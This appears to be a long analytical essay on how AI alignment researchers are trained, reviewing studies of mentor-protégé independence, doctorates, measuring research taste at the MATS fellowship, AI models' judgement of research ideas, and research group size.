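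Some mentees only followed (a new-topic share of zero), some only innovated (a share of one), and the rest did both. Among the most-cited 20% of mentees, most did both. This group was less likely than mentees overall to only follow, and slightly less likely to only innovate.

Mentees also earned the smallest share of their impact in their mentors' primary topics. In chemistry, about 37% had more impact than their mentor in the mentor's secondary topics but less in the primary ones, and only about 3% had more in the primary ones. This is partly expected, because mentors have by definition published relatively little on their secondary topics, which makes their impact there easier to exceed. A more informative finding is that the highly cited mentees who eventually overtook their mentors had worked extensively on secondary topics from the start.

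To measure how far a mentee had moved, Xing and colleagues counted the links on the shortest path between each of the mentee's papers and each of the mentor's, and took the average, *L*. They then fitted a curve of the form

impact = *a* + *bL* − *cL*²

while controlling for productivity, the mentor's citations and other differences. With *b* and *c* both positive, impact rises with distance, peaks at *L* = *b*/2*c* and then falls, in an inverted U. All three fields showed this shape. It also appeared when they ignored citations and measured distance by how similar a language model judged the titles and abstracts to be. So moderate distance went with the most impact, although the full set of variables explained only 16 to 20% of the variation between scientists.

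In chemistry and neuroscience, mentees who wrote more papers with their mentors after the first five years had less impact over their careers. In physics, the same was true of joint papers written during the first five years. But mentees who shared more collaborators with their mentors had more impact in every field, so it seems possible to stop working on a mentor's projects while still working with the mentor's collaborators.

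The regressions covered only people whose careers lasted at least 30 years. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that this excludes anyone who tried to become independent early and then left academia. If many people who moved a long way failed and quit, the far side of the curve should be lower than it appears. The ten-paper minimum also hides failures, because a mentee who started a new line of work and gave up after four papers would count as having no new topic.

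### Students of future prizewinners

*Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields* (Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi, 2020) studied 37,157 mentors and protégés in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics. It put mentors into groups of six with similar records on eleven measures, including citations, number of students and university rank. One mentor in each group later won a scientific prize. Students who graduated before the prize could not have benefited from its fame while they trained, and the other five mentors in the group looked just as good at the time.

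After further controls, the future winners' students were about twice as likely to win prizes. The two groups had started out in almost equally prestigious jobs. For roughly the first ten years the future winners' students were behind, averaging 28 citations a year against 37, but they later overtook the other group. A comparison after five years would therefore have favored the mentors whose students did less well in the long run.

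Ma and colleagues also found that protégés did better when they worked on different topics from their mentors and coauthored a smaller share of their work with them. In the paper's regression table, each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of papers coauthored with the mentor was associated with about 24% lower odds of winning a prize. The figure in the paper's text works out to about 14%.

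This evidence is weaker than the evidence that the mentor matters. The study matched mentors who were alike, but it did not make the protégés who kept writing with a mentor comparable to those who stopped. It also excluded citations to papers that protégés wrote with their mentors, which put protégés whose best work was with a mentor at a disadvantage on any citation-based measure.

Xing and colleagues found that protégés do best at a certain distance from their mentors, while Ma and colleagues found that more distance was better. These findings can both be right, because Ma and colleagues fitted a straight line, which cannot show a peak and will slope upwards if most protégés stay closer to their mentors than is best for them. The studies also measured different outcomes, and a break with the past may help more in winning prizes than in gaining citations.

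### Computer scientists who stop writing with their advisors

Computer science is closer to alignment research. Soon after Ariel Rosenfeld started a university job in Israel, his department chair reprimanded him for publishing a few more papers with his doctoral advisor. Rosenfeld found no research that supported the chair, so he studied the question himself. In *Should Young Computer Scientists Stop Collaborating with their Doctoral Advisors?*, Rosenfeld and Maksimov (2022) followed 3,401 people who were still publishing at least five years after their doctorates, 993 of them at least ten years after. An algorithm sorted them by the share of each year's papers that they wrote with their advisors.

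| After the doctorate, joint papers with the advisor | Share of papers with the advisor during the doctorate | Share of the 5-year group | Share of the 10-year group | Average citations, 5-year group | Average citations, 10-year group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped almost at once | 49% | 57.3% | 60.3% | 2,311 | 4,520 |
| Tailed off over about five years | 61% | 34.0% | 36.7% | 1,924 | 3,682 |
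| Continued | 69% | 8.7% | 3.0% | 1,622 | 2,541 |

Researchers who stopped writing papers with their advisors almost immediately after graduating clearly had more citations than the others. The difference between those who stopped gradually and those who continued could be due to chance, and only 30 people in the ten-year group had continued. Rosenfeld and Maksimov conclude that young computer scientists should stop, and "the sooner - the better". One exception is Zhu Han of the University of Houston, who has written almost 50 papers with his advisor since graduating in 2003 and is among the most cited 1% of researchers in the world.

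Rosenfeld and Maksimov also suggest that people who keep writing with their advisors are less likely to stay in research, because they make up 8.7% of the first group but 3% of the second, and their careers are about 10% shorter. Right-censoring could explain much of this, because the data ended in 2020. Recent graduates write more with their advisors than earlier ones did, and many had not yet had the ten years needed to qualify for the second group. The people who kept writing with their advisors had also graduated a year and a half later on average, which is 10% of a fifteen-year career.

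### Do able people simply leave sooner?

Independence and success can be correlated even if neither causes the other. Suppose 50 of 100 graduates are full of ideas and will each earn 3,000 citations, and the other 50 will each earn 1,500, whether or not they keep working with their advisors. If 40 of the first group and 20 of the second stop working with their advisors, those who leave will average 2,500 citations and those who stay will average 1,875.

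Computer scientists who stopped writing with their advisors had already written fewer of their student papers with them, 49% compared with 69% for those who continued. Rosenfeld and Maksimov reply that people who stopped at once and people who tailed off had equally successful advisors, and so were probably equally promising. But students can differ in ability even when they share an advisor. Better evidence that the groups were similar is that those who stopped and those who continued had published about the same number of papers as students, 4.08 and 3.95. The people who continued were evidently productive, but a count of papers can't show whether the ideas were their own.

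Reputation could also explain the pattern. Ma and colleagues suggest that joint papers may hurt protégés by making them seem to lack independence, and Rosenfeld's department chair seems to have thought this way. If committees mark researchers down for publishing with their advisors, stopping will help their careers even when it doesn't improve their research.

The French results are less favourable to independence. Students whose theses differed more from their supervisors' work were more likely to start an academic career, and those who did went on to publish more papers. But their papers received fewer citations, and they were less likely to get an academic job abroad. Among those who stayed in academia, independence was associated with better results in mathematics and physics and worse results in engineering and in the life sciences and chemistry. Independent students also tended to have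 supervisors with few collaborators and little impact, so some of them may have worked alone because nobody was helping them.

Patsali and colleagues describe one study of training itself, by Yoshioka-Kobayashi and Shibayama, which used data that included 188 life-science doctoral students in Japan. It found that people whose training encouraged them to explore original subjects were more independent after graduating. The study is small, and students who want to choose their own subjects may seek out supervisors who allow it. Still, it is more useful for designing a programme than a comparison of people who left with people who stayed.

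Independence probably does some good if it comes after a period of close guidance. The German mathematics students who suddenly lost their professors' guidance in 1933 did worse. No one knows how much good independence does, because no one has separated its effect from that of ability.

### Several mentors, but no comparison of cohorts

None of these studies compares cohort training with training under a single advisor. The datasets link each scientist to one or more mentors, but do not record whether the scientist also had a shared first year, a second reader or classmates. The studies therefore provide evidence about what independent researchers do, but very little about which training structure produces them.

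The closest evidence concerns people with more than one mentor. *A genealogical approach to academic success* (Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck, 2020) studied over 95,000 scientists in mathematics and related parts of physics and chemistry. Those who had several doctoral supervisors later supervised more doctoral students than those who had one. Scientists whose supervisors had more diverse expertise were more likely to supervise many students, but also more likely to supervise none.

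Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018), in *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, found something similar in biomedicine. Trainees were more likely to get an independent research post if their doctoral and postdoctoral mentors had published on dissimilar subjects and their own work combined the two. This supports learning from more than one person, which cohort programmes make easier. But these trainees worked with their mentors one after the other, over several years, so the finding supports two successive apprenticeships more than a few weeks in each of three laboratories.

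### What a three-month project can show

Employers in alignment have to judge researchers' independence long before those researchers have a citation record. Some of MATS Research's interviewees complained that you often can't tell from a three-month fellowship project whether someone is independent or does well only under close supervision.

A good result at the end of a twelve-week fellowship doesn't show whether the fellow can work independently. Suppose two fellows each agree on a topic with a mentor in the second week and meet the mentor every week. One would have managed alone, while the other spent a month measuring the wrong thing until the mentor noticed. Their final talks may look equally good, and even the mentor may not know what the first fellow would have done without the meetings. Judging independence requires watching a fellow choose a question, run into trouble and decide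 whether to carry on. Gleave, Ortega and McGowan estimate in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* that testing one idea can easily take six months. AI agents may have shortened that for experiments that consist mostly of code, but twelve weeks still leaves little time for a second idea after the first has failed.

The MATS extension gives fellows another 6 to 12 months, during which they are supposed to work with more autonomy. The employers wanted to assess people for longer in realistic conditions, and the extension comes close to that. Some of them also wanted four-week trials, but these would show even less about independence than a fellowship does.

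Extra time alone is not enough, since a fellow can spend all of it finishing the mentor's project. The extension would show more about fellows' independence if they had to choose a second project and write down their reasons before hearing the mentor's opinion. Xing and colleagues' results suggest choosing that project from the mentor's side interests, where the mentor knows enough to judge the work but has not already done the obvious things. That is a guess, because it applies a finding about 30-year careers in laboratory science to a few months of work on language models.

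Mentors may also be poor judges of independence. Ma and colleagues cite an older study in which 62 highly productive mentors, asked about their most successful protégés, overwhelmingly named people whose careers were essentially identical to their own. A fellow who thinks the mentor's agenda is mistaken could be the most independent person in the stream and still get a lukewarm endorsement. The blind review of extension applications provides some protection against this.

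### Whether to do a doctorate

A doctorate gives people far more time to develop independence, but researchers disagree about whether alignment research is too urgent to wait for people to finish one. Adam Gleave, who runs the research nonprofit FAR.AI and did a doctorate at Berkeley, thinks a doctorate should be the default for anyone who wants to become a "research lead", someone who generates and filters research ideas and decides how to respond to results. Gleave does not recommend it for most other roles. A future research engineer, for example, would learn faster on a good engineering team.

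The argument for working under an advisor depends on feedback. Someone working alone may need six months to find out that an idea was bad, whereas a good advisor can often say so in a week and explain why. The student learns to predict the advisor's judgement, then that of other professors and senior students, and eventually starts to disagree with them for good reasons. With three to five years of funding and a fairly hands-off advisor, a student has time to try at least two ambitious agendas and see one fail. Junior staff at companies and nonprofits usually work on an agenda set by someone else. Independent researchers can choose their own but often have no mentor, and Gleave thinks most people need at least an hour with one every other week.

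*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, a post by someone who quit a German doctorate in technical AI safety, describes the feedback differently. Projects last months or years, and students often work alone and may see their supervisor, who may not be an expert in their area, once a week. Some students are hired for a particular grant and have little freedom, and even the others are unlikely to pursue an idea their supervisor hates. The writer regularly dropped ideas because academics lack the computing power and access to unreleased models that some safety research requires, though work on interpretability or evaluations often needs less. The post still lists research taste among the good reasons to do a doctorate, because students can have ideas, watch them fail and gradually get better at judging them.

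Both writers draw on personal experience, and each one's choice worked out well. They agree that much depends on the advisor and that academia rewards publishable work whether or not it makes AI safer. Gleave thinks a doctorate trains people to predict whether a project will work but does little to help them judge whether the result would matter for safety. A student whose advisor has other interests could therefore become fully independent and still need to learn how to choose alignment problems.

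Working with a top researcher may leave a student less independent, a trade-off that neither post discusses. Gleave advises students to work with the best researchers they can, and the results for future prizewinners support this. But the computer scientists who kept writing papers with their advisors had more successful advisors than the rest, and the French students of high-impact supervisors stayed closer to their supervisors' topics. A student who joins a famous group should probably ask how many of its recent graduates now work on something the professor did not suggest.

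The strongest objection is that training takes too long. Gleave estimates that training a research lead takes about five years, and accepts that this looks unattractive to anyone who expects AI to transform the world within that time. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher much sooner than that. *Whether you should do a PhD doesn’t depend much on timelines* argues that such forecasts should affect the decision to do a PhD less than people think, except when the PhD is purely for building skills. It also notes that if transformative AI arrives soon, it will probably come from scaling up current systems, which are harder to study at a university.

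The risk is smaller for people who are willing to leave. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, addressed to junior safety researchers, including recent MATS fellows, points out that applying takes fairly little effort and that students who start a PhD don't have to finish it. A reader of the post against doctorates replied that they are the easiest research funding to get for people who don't already have a doctorate, and that students can do fellowships along the way. Before starting, the post's writer had planned to reconsider at a later date, and by then was unhappy, unproductive and no longer convinced that the work mattered. A student who does the same loses a year or two if the choice turns out to be bad. Students with an advisor who cares about alignment also risk less, because their research can be useful before they graduate.

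## Can research taste be taught and measured?

Advocates of apprenticeship argue that beginners pick up research taste mainly as tacit knowledge from a senior researcher. If they are right, programmes need a great deal of mentors' time. Programmes need less if they can select people who already have taste, or if trainees can develop it by practising with one another.

### A choice between two projects

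Suppose a fellow has twelve weeks and two ideas, both about probes. A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity, in this case to detect when the model is lying.

In project A, the fellow would train a new probe on several thousand true and false statements. The probe would be working within two weeks and would probably classify more than 90% of the statements correctly. In project B, the fellow would test existing probes on a model trained to conceal something, so that the fellow knows when the model is lying. Preparing that model might take four weeks, and it might never learn to conceal anything convincingly, in which case there would be no result.

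Beginners are often drawn to A because it will work. An experienced researcher is more likely to ask what anyone would do differently after seeing the result. If several probes already score above 90% on such statements, another one changes little. The probe could also score highly because it has learned to recognise false sentences rather than a model's attempt to deceive. B is useful either way, because failure would teach developers not to rely on the probes, and success would give them a reason to try the probes on real systems.

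The mentor may also know that another group has already released a model trained to keep a secret. The riskiest part of B then takes two days instead of four weeks, and the fellow can run one old probe on that model before committing to the project. Noticing that a quick test exists is as much a part of research taste as recognizing which question matters.

Another good mentor might expect future models to be able to fool any probe, and so reject both projects. No result available this year would show which mentor was right.

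### Practising on predictions

Chris Olah, who studies how neural networks work internally, explains in his rough notes *Research Taste Exercises* (2021) that taste is hard to develop because researchers find out only a few times a year whether an idea was good. A researcher who picks the better of two projects 65% of the time does much better than chance, but by a standard calculation it would take about 67 choices to show this reliably, or more than 33 years at six months a project. Learning from those choices is also slow, because a project's success depends partly on luck as well as on the quality of the idea.

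Olah suggests getting much more feedback, even though it will be worse. In the first of five exercises, a trainee lists research ideas, a respected mentor rates each from 1 to 10, and the two discuss the ratings that the trainee still disagrees with after thinking them over. The exercise probably teaches more if the trainee writes down a rating and a reason for each idea beforehand. Suppose a trainee brings 20 ideas and the two sets of ratings differ by three points or more on five of them. They spend an hour on those five, and the trainee restates the mentor's reasoning until the mentor agrees that the restatement is accurate. A month later they repeat the exercise with 20 new ideas and see whether the gaps have narrowed. The trainee gets 20 judgements in each session, compared with perhaps two real research outcomes in a year.

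Trainees can also predict the results of experiments, which gives them feedback that doesn't depend on a person's opinion. Before running an experiment, they write down the result they expect and how confident they are. If the prediction is wrong, they work out whether the cause was a false assumption, a bug or chance. They can also read the methods section of a paper and guess the findings before reading them, although they will see fewer failures this way because journals publish more successes. Olah suggests watching for other people who try an idea the trainee once had, so that the trainee learns how it turned out without doing the work.

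This helps much more with small decisions than with large ones. A twelve-week fellowship has room for about 60 one-day experiments but only one project, so fellows will probably get better at designing experiments long before they get better at choosing problems.

Peers can supply much of the practice. If ten fellows each announce one experiment a week and everyone predicts the results, each fellow can check 120 predictions over the fellowship instead of 12, and no mentor has to attend. Peers can also ask for the reasons behind a prediction and point out papers someone has missed. They are much less useful for judging whether a problem matters, since they are beginners too.

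A mentor's rating may also be wrong. Olah warns that a researcher's advisor and collaborators probably shape their taste a lot, and recommends asking what the whole group has got wrong in recent years. Christian Szegedy, a machine-learning researcher, replied to Olah's notes that most of the errors in his research came from listening to respected mentors' criticism. Olah saw a lot of truth in this but warned of survivorship bias, and suspected that many doctoral students would struggle to set their own agenda from the start.

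Nobody seems to have tested whether these exercises work. Olah reports only his impression that they helped him and the occasional person he mentored.

### A taste test for applicants

MATS tried to measure taste directly when it chose its fellows for summer 2026. An unsigned analysis of MATS's selection data, dated 10 May 2026, describes the results along with data from four earlier cohorts. About 2,200 people applied. MATS used a language model to grade their applications, and the applicants with the best general scores could apply to individual streams. For technical research, the general score was weighted 50% on research skills, 35% on technical execution and 15% on soft skills.

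Many of the technical streams also asked applicants to take a taste test, in which they evaluated a hypothetical research direction involving nanobots. The analysis section *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* compares the scores of 393 people who took the test with mentors' decisions. Mentors ranked 103 of them, meaning that at least one stream listed each of these people as a preferred applicant.

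The analysis measures prediction by the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen ranked applicant scored higher than a randomly chosen unranked one. Suppose mentors ranked two applicants, who scored 60 and 50, and left three unranked, who scored 55, 45 and 40. The ranked applicant has the higher score in five of the six possible ranked-unranked pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. A perfect test would have an AUC of 1, and random scores would give 0.5 on average.

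The taste test had an AUC of 0.634, meaning that a ranked applicant scored higher than an unranked one in about 63 of every 100 pairs. The general score did about as well among the same people, with an AUC of 0.624. The results were this close partly because everyone who took the taste test had already done well on the general score, so their general scores varied less. Among all the technical applicants who reached that stage, the general score's AUC was 0.68.

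| Result on the taste test | Applicants | Average score | Share ranked by a mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds expectations | 55 | 64.4 | 47% |
| Meets expectations | 173 | 53.2 | 28% |
| Near expectations | 91 | 45.9 | 21% |
| Below expectations | 50 | 34.6 | 12% |
| Flagged for misusing AI tools | 24 | 64.2 | 12% |

The 24 applicants flagged for misusing AI scored almost as high as the best group, but mentors ranked only three of them. Including them in the analysis lowered the test's AUC somewhat. Their high scores also suggest that an AI model could already write an excellent answer to a test meant to measure human taste.

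The taste test and the general score were almost uncorrelated (0.03). The test measured something that mentors valued and the general score missed, so using both should predict mentors' choices better than using either alone. Another part of the analysis, *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?*, found that adding the taste test raised the AUC from 0.624 to 0.669. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from −0.005 to 0.095, so adding the test could be worthless or quite useful.

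These figures show how well the test predicted which applicants mentors chose, not how well anyone did research. A test could predict those choices well by measuring who thinks like the mentors. The mentors also seem to have seen the scores, because according to the analysis, streams "looked past the score" of people who had cheated. If so, the test predicted their choices partly because they used it to choose. The fellowship was only beginning in May 2026, so MATS had no ratings of these fellows' work to compare with their scores.

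### What mentors' ratings measure

MATS has mentors' ratings for earlier cohorts, and they show that a test can predict who gets in without predicting how mentors later rate them. Applicants to three cohorts took the same timed coding test. *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports that the test predicted who would pass the mentors' bar with AUCs of 0.71, 0.70 and 0.78, but that among admitted fellows its correlations with mentors' later ratings were −0.11, −0.18 and +0.02.

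Coding ability may still matter, because mentors rated only people they had admitted, and an applicant with a poor coding score presumably needed some other strength to get in. In all three cohorts, the better coders received somewhat lower ratings for commitment to the programme's mission, as one would expect if strong commitment had won places for some weaker coders. But the result does show that, among already strong applicants, coding scores hardly predict how mentors will rate them.

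The rest of the application predicted ratings only somewhat better. In *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, application data explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in the three cohorts. These percentages are probably too high, because each model was tested on the same 55 to 67 fellows it was fitted to. With 55 people, eight predictors made of random numbers would explain about 15% of the variation on average.

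Mentors score fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission, but not on research taste. These four ratings also overlap. *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that a single general factor explained 60% to 69% of the variation in them across four cohorts, which implies an average correlation of roughly 0.5 to 0.6 between any two ratings. The largest factor would explain about 25% if the ratings were unrelated and 100% if they were perfectly correlated.

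The analysis attributes the similarity of each fellow's marks to a halo effect, in which a mentor impressed by a fellow in one respect also marks the fellow up in others. But some fellows may be better at everything, and independent ratings from a second mentor would help distinguish the two explanations. Either way, the employers who asked MATS for separate marks on taste, speed, communication and independence might learn little more from the four marks than from one.

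MATS's closest thing to a sample of fellows' research taste is the research plan they write during the programme, which reviewers grade. *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* found that the grades' correlations with mentors' ratings were 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in successive cohorts, and that their correlations with whether fellows later published were close to zero. The latest cohort had only about six months to publish, so its publication correlation means little yet. But reviewers and mentors barely agreed even though they judged the same people at about the same time.

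Past publications were a better predictor of later ones. In *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, models using application data predicted who would publish after the programme with AUCs of 0.72 to 0.78. In the two latest cohorts, the reviewers' score for an applicant's publication record contributed most to the predictions. These figures are also optimistic, because the samples were small and the analysis tested each model on the same people used to build it. They may mean only that people who already know how to publish continue to do so.

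### Judgements from people who have seen the work

*Predictors of Student Productivity in Biomedical Graduate School Applications* (Hall, O'Connell and Cook, 2017) tested whether anything in doctoral applications predicted a more useful outcome, the number of papers on which each student was first author. In this field, the first author is usually the person who did most of the work. The study followed all 280 students who entered a biomedical doctoral programme at the University of North Carolina between 2008 and 2010.

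Only the recommenders' ratings separated the most productive students from the least productive. Test scores, grades, months of earlier research and interviews with about five faculty members did not. Each applicant's three referees, usually former research supervisors, had rated the applicant on a scale from "exceptional" (scored as 1) to "below average" (5). Students who went on to write at least three first-author papers had an average rating of 1.60, compared with 1.93 for those who appeared only as minor authors. Students with no papers averaged 1.82, which was too close to 1.60 to rule out chance. The 78 students with the best ratings wrote an average of 1.92 first-author papers, while the groups with the weakest ratings averaged about 1.1.

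The likely explanation is that referees had watched the applicant do research for months, whereas each interviewer had half an hour. Alignment employers likewise told MATS Research that they trust colleagues who have worked with a candidate. But the ratings did not predict who would finish or how quickly, and a count of papers is weak evidence of whether the problems were worth solving. Like MATS, the university could follow only the people it had admitted. A later study by Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues of students training as both doctors and researchers also found that applicants' scores and records did not predict who would drop out or how long the rest would take.

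At MATS, references from people at AI safety organisations are better than other references at predicting which applicants mentors will rank. They are less useful for predicting how fellows perform. *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* could examine only one cohort. It found a small relationship, which the rest of the application mostly accounted for, according to the overall analysis.

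MATS alumni might know whether the programme improved their judgement. In a survey from the third quarter of 2025, 32 of 123 respondents credited it with increasing their research or technical skill. Another 30 mentioned a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections, 21 a mentor's reference and 13 individual support from staff. According to the accompanying summary, alumni credited connections and résumés more than skill, but skill ranks narrowly first in the table. Alumni chose whether to respond, and those who did were probably the more successful and engaged ones. The survey also combined research skill with technical skill, so someone who learned to code faster counts the same as someone who learned to choose better problems.

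### How well experts and AI models judge ideas

Researchers who want AI systems to choose research projects have had to find ways to score judgement. Several of their tests include human experts for comparison, and the experts did worse than one might expect.

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave 25 natural language processing researchers 45 pairs of competing ideas from published papers, such as two ways of getting a model to ignore its safety training. Five researchers judged each pair, choosing the idea they thought had done better on a set of benchmarks. The majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, slightly worse than chance, even though individual researchers agreed with their group's majority 75.1% of the time.

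That agreement is inflated because each person's own vote counts towards the majority. Five people tossing coins would each agree with their majority 69% of the time on average. The experts' agreement was still too far above that to be luck over 45 pairs, so they probably shared some opinions about what makes a good idea, but those opinions didn't help them predict results. Wen and colleagues found that ideas with complicated mathematics often misled people. The experts spent about nine minutes on each pair and might have done better with more time, but reviewers and mentors often have to judge quickly too.

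GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, was also close to chance until Wen and colleagues trained it on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs. With a tool for finding related papers, it then got 77% right on the full test of 1,585 pairs and 64.4% right on the 45 pairs the experts judged. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) later trained much smaller models on the same task.

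*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) reports the closest test for alignment. Ten AI safety researchers scored 135 model-written research proposals, with four researchers reading each one. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Discussion did not raise overall agreement. Researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time before discussion and 49% afterwards. For judgements in which the researcher reported strong confidence, agreement after discussion was 68%.

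Baig and colleagues used recordings of the discussions to work out why researchers had disagreed. In 17% of cases one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know about relevant earlier work. A peer could correct either problem. In 23% of cases they made different predictions, for instance about how widely a technique would work, and in 21% they weighted importance, tractability and novelty differently. An experiment might resolve a disagreement about predictions, but nothing a mentor can measure will settle how much novelty should count.

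Baig and colleagues then kept 92 pairs of proposals where a confident researcher had seen a clear difference. They estimate that other researchers agree with those preferences 77% of the time. The best model they tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with them 60% of the time. The score measures agreement with researchers because there is no record of which proposals would have succeeded.

Models do far better when the feedback is quick. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models and 24 human experts eight research problems, such as choosing training data for a language model. The model or expert designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote all the code so that programming skill made no difference. Each attempt had 40 hours on one high-end chip. Opus 5.5 matched the best expert's result with less than half the computing time (a ratio of 2.3,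 95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). For the leading models, this ratio has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick, easily checked results, so this is evidence about designing experiments, not about choosing what to study.

When models have to choose their own questions, the results are weaker. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had six models propose and rank small experiments based on recent papers, then have other agents run them all. AI judges considered 194 of the 415 proposals sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of those went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way. The experiment a model ranked highest was no more clearly the best than the one it wrote down first. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals with what researchers in the same areas went on to do. The models often found the right general direction but not the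 specific approaches that people pursued. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge 1,099 machine-learning proposals and, by Kanke's account, the models were strongly biased towards approval.

### Taught, selected or shared with the judge

At least one part of taste, predicting which ideas will win, can be learned from feedback alone. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from about 52% to 77% after training on 6,000 outcomes, with no explanation of why each idea had won. People can't study that many outcomes in a fellowship, but fellows who predict the results of one another's experiments get more of this feedback than most researchers do. Ordinary research experience does not seem to provide enough of it, since the experts in the same study had published an average of 19 papers each and did no better than chance.

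Some of what looks like teaching is selection. Applicants to MATS had different scores on the taste test before the programme began, and mentors preferred those with higher scores. If a stream's fellows later show good judgement, some of them will have had it when they arrived, as some of the Nobel laureates' apprentices presumably did.

Taste is hardest to distinguish from agreement with the judge when it concerns the choice of problems. A fellow who practises predicting a mentor's ratings will learn that mentor's taste, good or bad, and the mentor will then be pleased with the fellow's judgement. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) trained a model on citations, which has a similar effect on a larger scale because the model learns what scientists will want to cite. Shared taste is still worth having if the judge is good. The German mathematicians Waldinger studied did better work when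 they trained in stronger departments, so students probably acquire something useful from good researchers. But no one has shown that a few months with an alignment mentor improves a fellow's choice of problems by any standard other than mentors' opinions.

It would be easier for MATS than for most programmes to test whether research taste can be taught. It could give a test of research taste to new fellows and to applicants who narrowly missed a place, and ask both groups to predict the results of a set of experiments. After twelve weeks, it could repeat both exercises with new questions. If fellows improved more than the others at predicting results, the programme would have taught them something about research. They might only have learned which answers mentors prefer if they improved on the taste test alone.

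## How many trainees can one mentor carry?

A mentor with ten trainees can see each of them for an hour a week, see each for six minutes, or meet them all together for an hour. Seeing each for an hour takes a quarter of a working week, and the other two options give each trainee less attention. University research groups range from one or two students to dozens, so comparing their former members provides some evidence of how much that attention matters.

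### Who stays and who succeeds

In *Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups*, Xing, Ma and colleagues (2022) compared trainees from big and small groups in chemistry, physics and neuroscience. They took records of who trained whom from the Academic Family Tree website and linked 309,654 scientists to about 9.2 million papers. For each trainee, they counted how many others shared the mentor. According to Physics World's *Early-career researchers in large research groups are more likely to leave academia*, they labelled a quarter of trainees as coming from big groups and a quarter from small ones. These labels are relative, so the study cannot show that a group becomes too big at, for example, eight students.

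Trainees from big groups were much less likely to stay in academia. In physics in 1990, 61% of trainees from small groups stayed, compared with 33% from big groups, a rate 46% lower. A later version of the study, published in Nature Human Behaviour in 2025, used data on more than 1.5 million researchers, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Larger research groups can hamper academic survival* (2025). Slashdot's *Study Reveals Lab Size Impacts PhD Students' Academic Careers* reports that this version estimated the rate for big groups to be 38% to 48% lower between the 1980s and 1995. Big groups are probably more common at famous universities, but NERDS, a Copenhagen research group that took part in the work, reports that the pattern held at institutions of different prestige.

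Those who did stay had more success if they came from big groups. Xing, Ma and colleagues ranked them by average citations per year and measured how over-represented big groups were near the top:

over-representation = (observed share − expected share) / expected share

If big groups had trained 40% of the people in the ranking but 50% of those at the top, the value would be 0.25. In physics it fell from 0.38 for people who graduated in the 1960s to 0.18 for those who graduated in the early 1990s, and in chemistry from 0.35 to 0.16. Big groups still had an advantage at the end of the period, but it was about half as large.

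Survivorship bias could produce this advantage even if big groups taught people nothing extra. Suppose 100 people with the same mix of abilities enter each kind of group, both groups get the same training, and the weakest people leave first. If 61 stay in the small groups and 33 in the big ones, the big groups keep only their best third, while the small groups also keep many people of middling ability. The average survivor from a big group will then do better.

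Counting everyone who started gives a different result. If 1,000 physicists start in small groups and 1,000 in big groups, about 610 and 330 of them stay, respectively. The top 5% of the 940 who stay is 47 people. If group size made no difference, 16 or 17 of them would come from big groups. Adding 18% raises that to about 19, which leaves 28 from small groups. On these figures, a physicist who started in a small group was more likely to end up among the most cited, because so many more people from small groups stayed.

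To make the comparison fairer, Xing, Ma and colleagues compared only trainees from big and small groups who fell into the same bands on measures such as the mentor's publications, citations and career stage, and the trainee's papers and citations in the first five years. Trainees from big groups still had lower odds of staying. Those who stayed still had higher odds of reaching the top 5% for citations in chemistry and physics, but the difference was not clear in neuroscience.

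Matching on early papers reduces survivorship bias because it compares people who looked equally strong at the start. Those people may still differ in determination and other traits that don't show in a publication record. Early papers are also partly a product of the training, so matching on them may remove some of the group's effect from the comparison. The evidence for the lower survival rate is therefore stronger than the evidence that big groups train people better.

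Mentors' attention may explain part of the difference in survival. In big groups, the trainees who stayed had written more papers with their mentor during training than those who left, whereas in small groups there was no noticeable difference. Perhaps mentors of big groups concentrate on a few people, who then do well. But they may choose people who would have stayed anyway, and a student who has already decided to leave has little reason to write another paper. The data also list only formal mentors, so they omit any postdoctoral researchers who did much of the supervising.

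Survival in academia is an awkward measure of success for alignment trainees. One reader of Slashdot's report pointed out that very large laboratories often have close ties to industry, which make it easy for their students to leave academia. An alignment researcher who leaves a university for a safety team at an AI company would count as a dropout in this study.

### A Swedish study of doctoral students

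*Academic breeding grounds* (Broström, 2018) reached a less favourable conclusion about large groups. Broström surveyed people who had received Swedish doctorates in science, engineering, mathematics or medicine in 2006, asked how many professors, postdocs and doctoral students had been in their group, and linked 734 of the responses to publication records up to 2011. The average group had about five doctoral students, three postdocs and one to two professors.

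Graduates had about 2.5% fewer citations for each additional doctoral student in their group, holding constant the number of senior people and the supervisor's own citations. About five more students, or one standard deviation, were associated with roughly 13% fewer citations. Graduates of groups with many students also had fewer co-authors per paper, which is consistent with their having received less help in meeting researchers elsewhere.

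The result is a correlation, and it could reflect able students avoiding crowded groups. Broström controlled for school grades and many other factors, and noted that few students had compared supervisors before choosing one. The result also held after excluding people who had entered through open competition with no earlier connection to the group. But it relies on people remembering the size of their group five years after leaving it.

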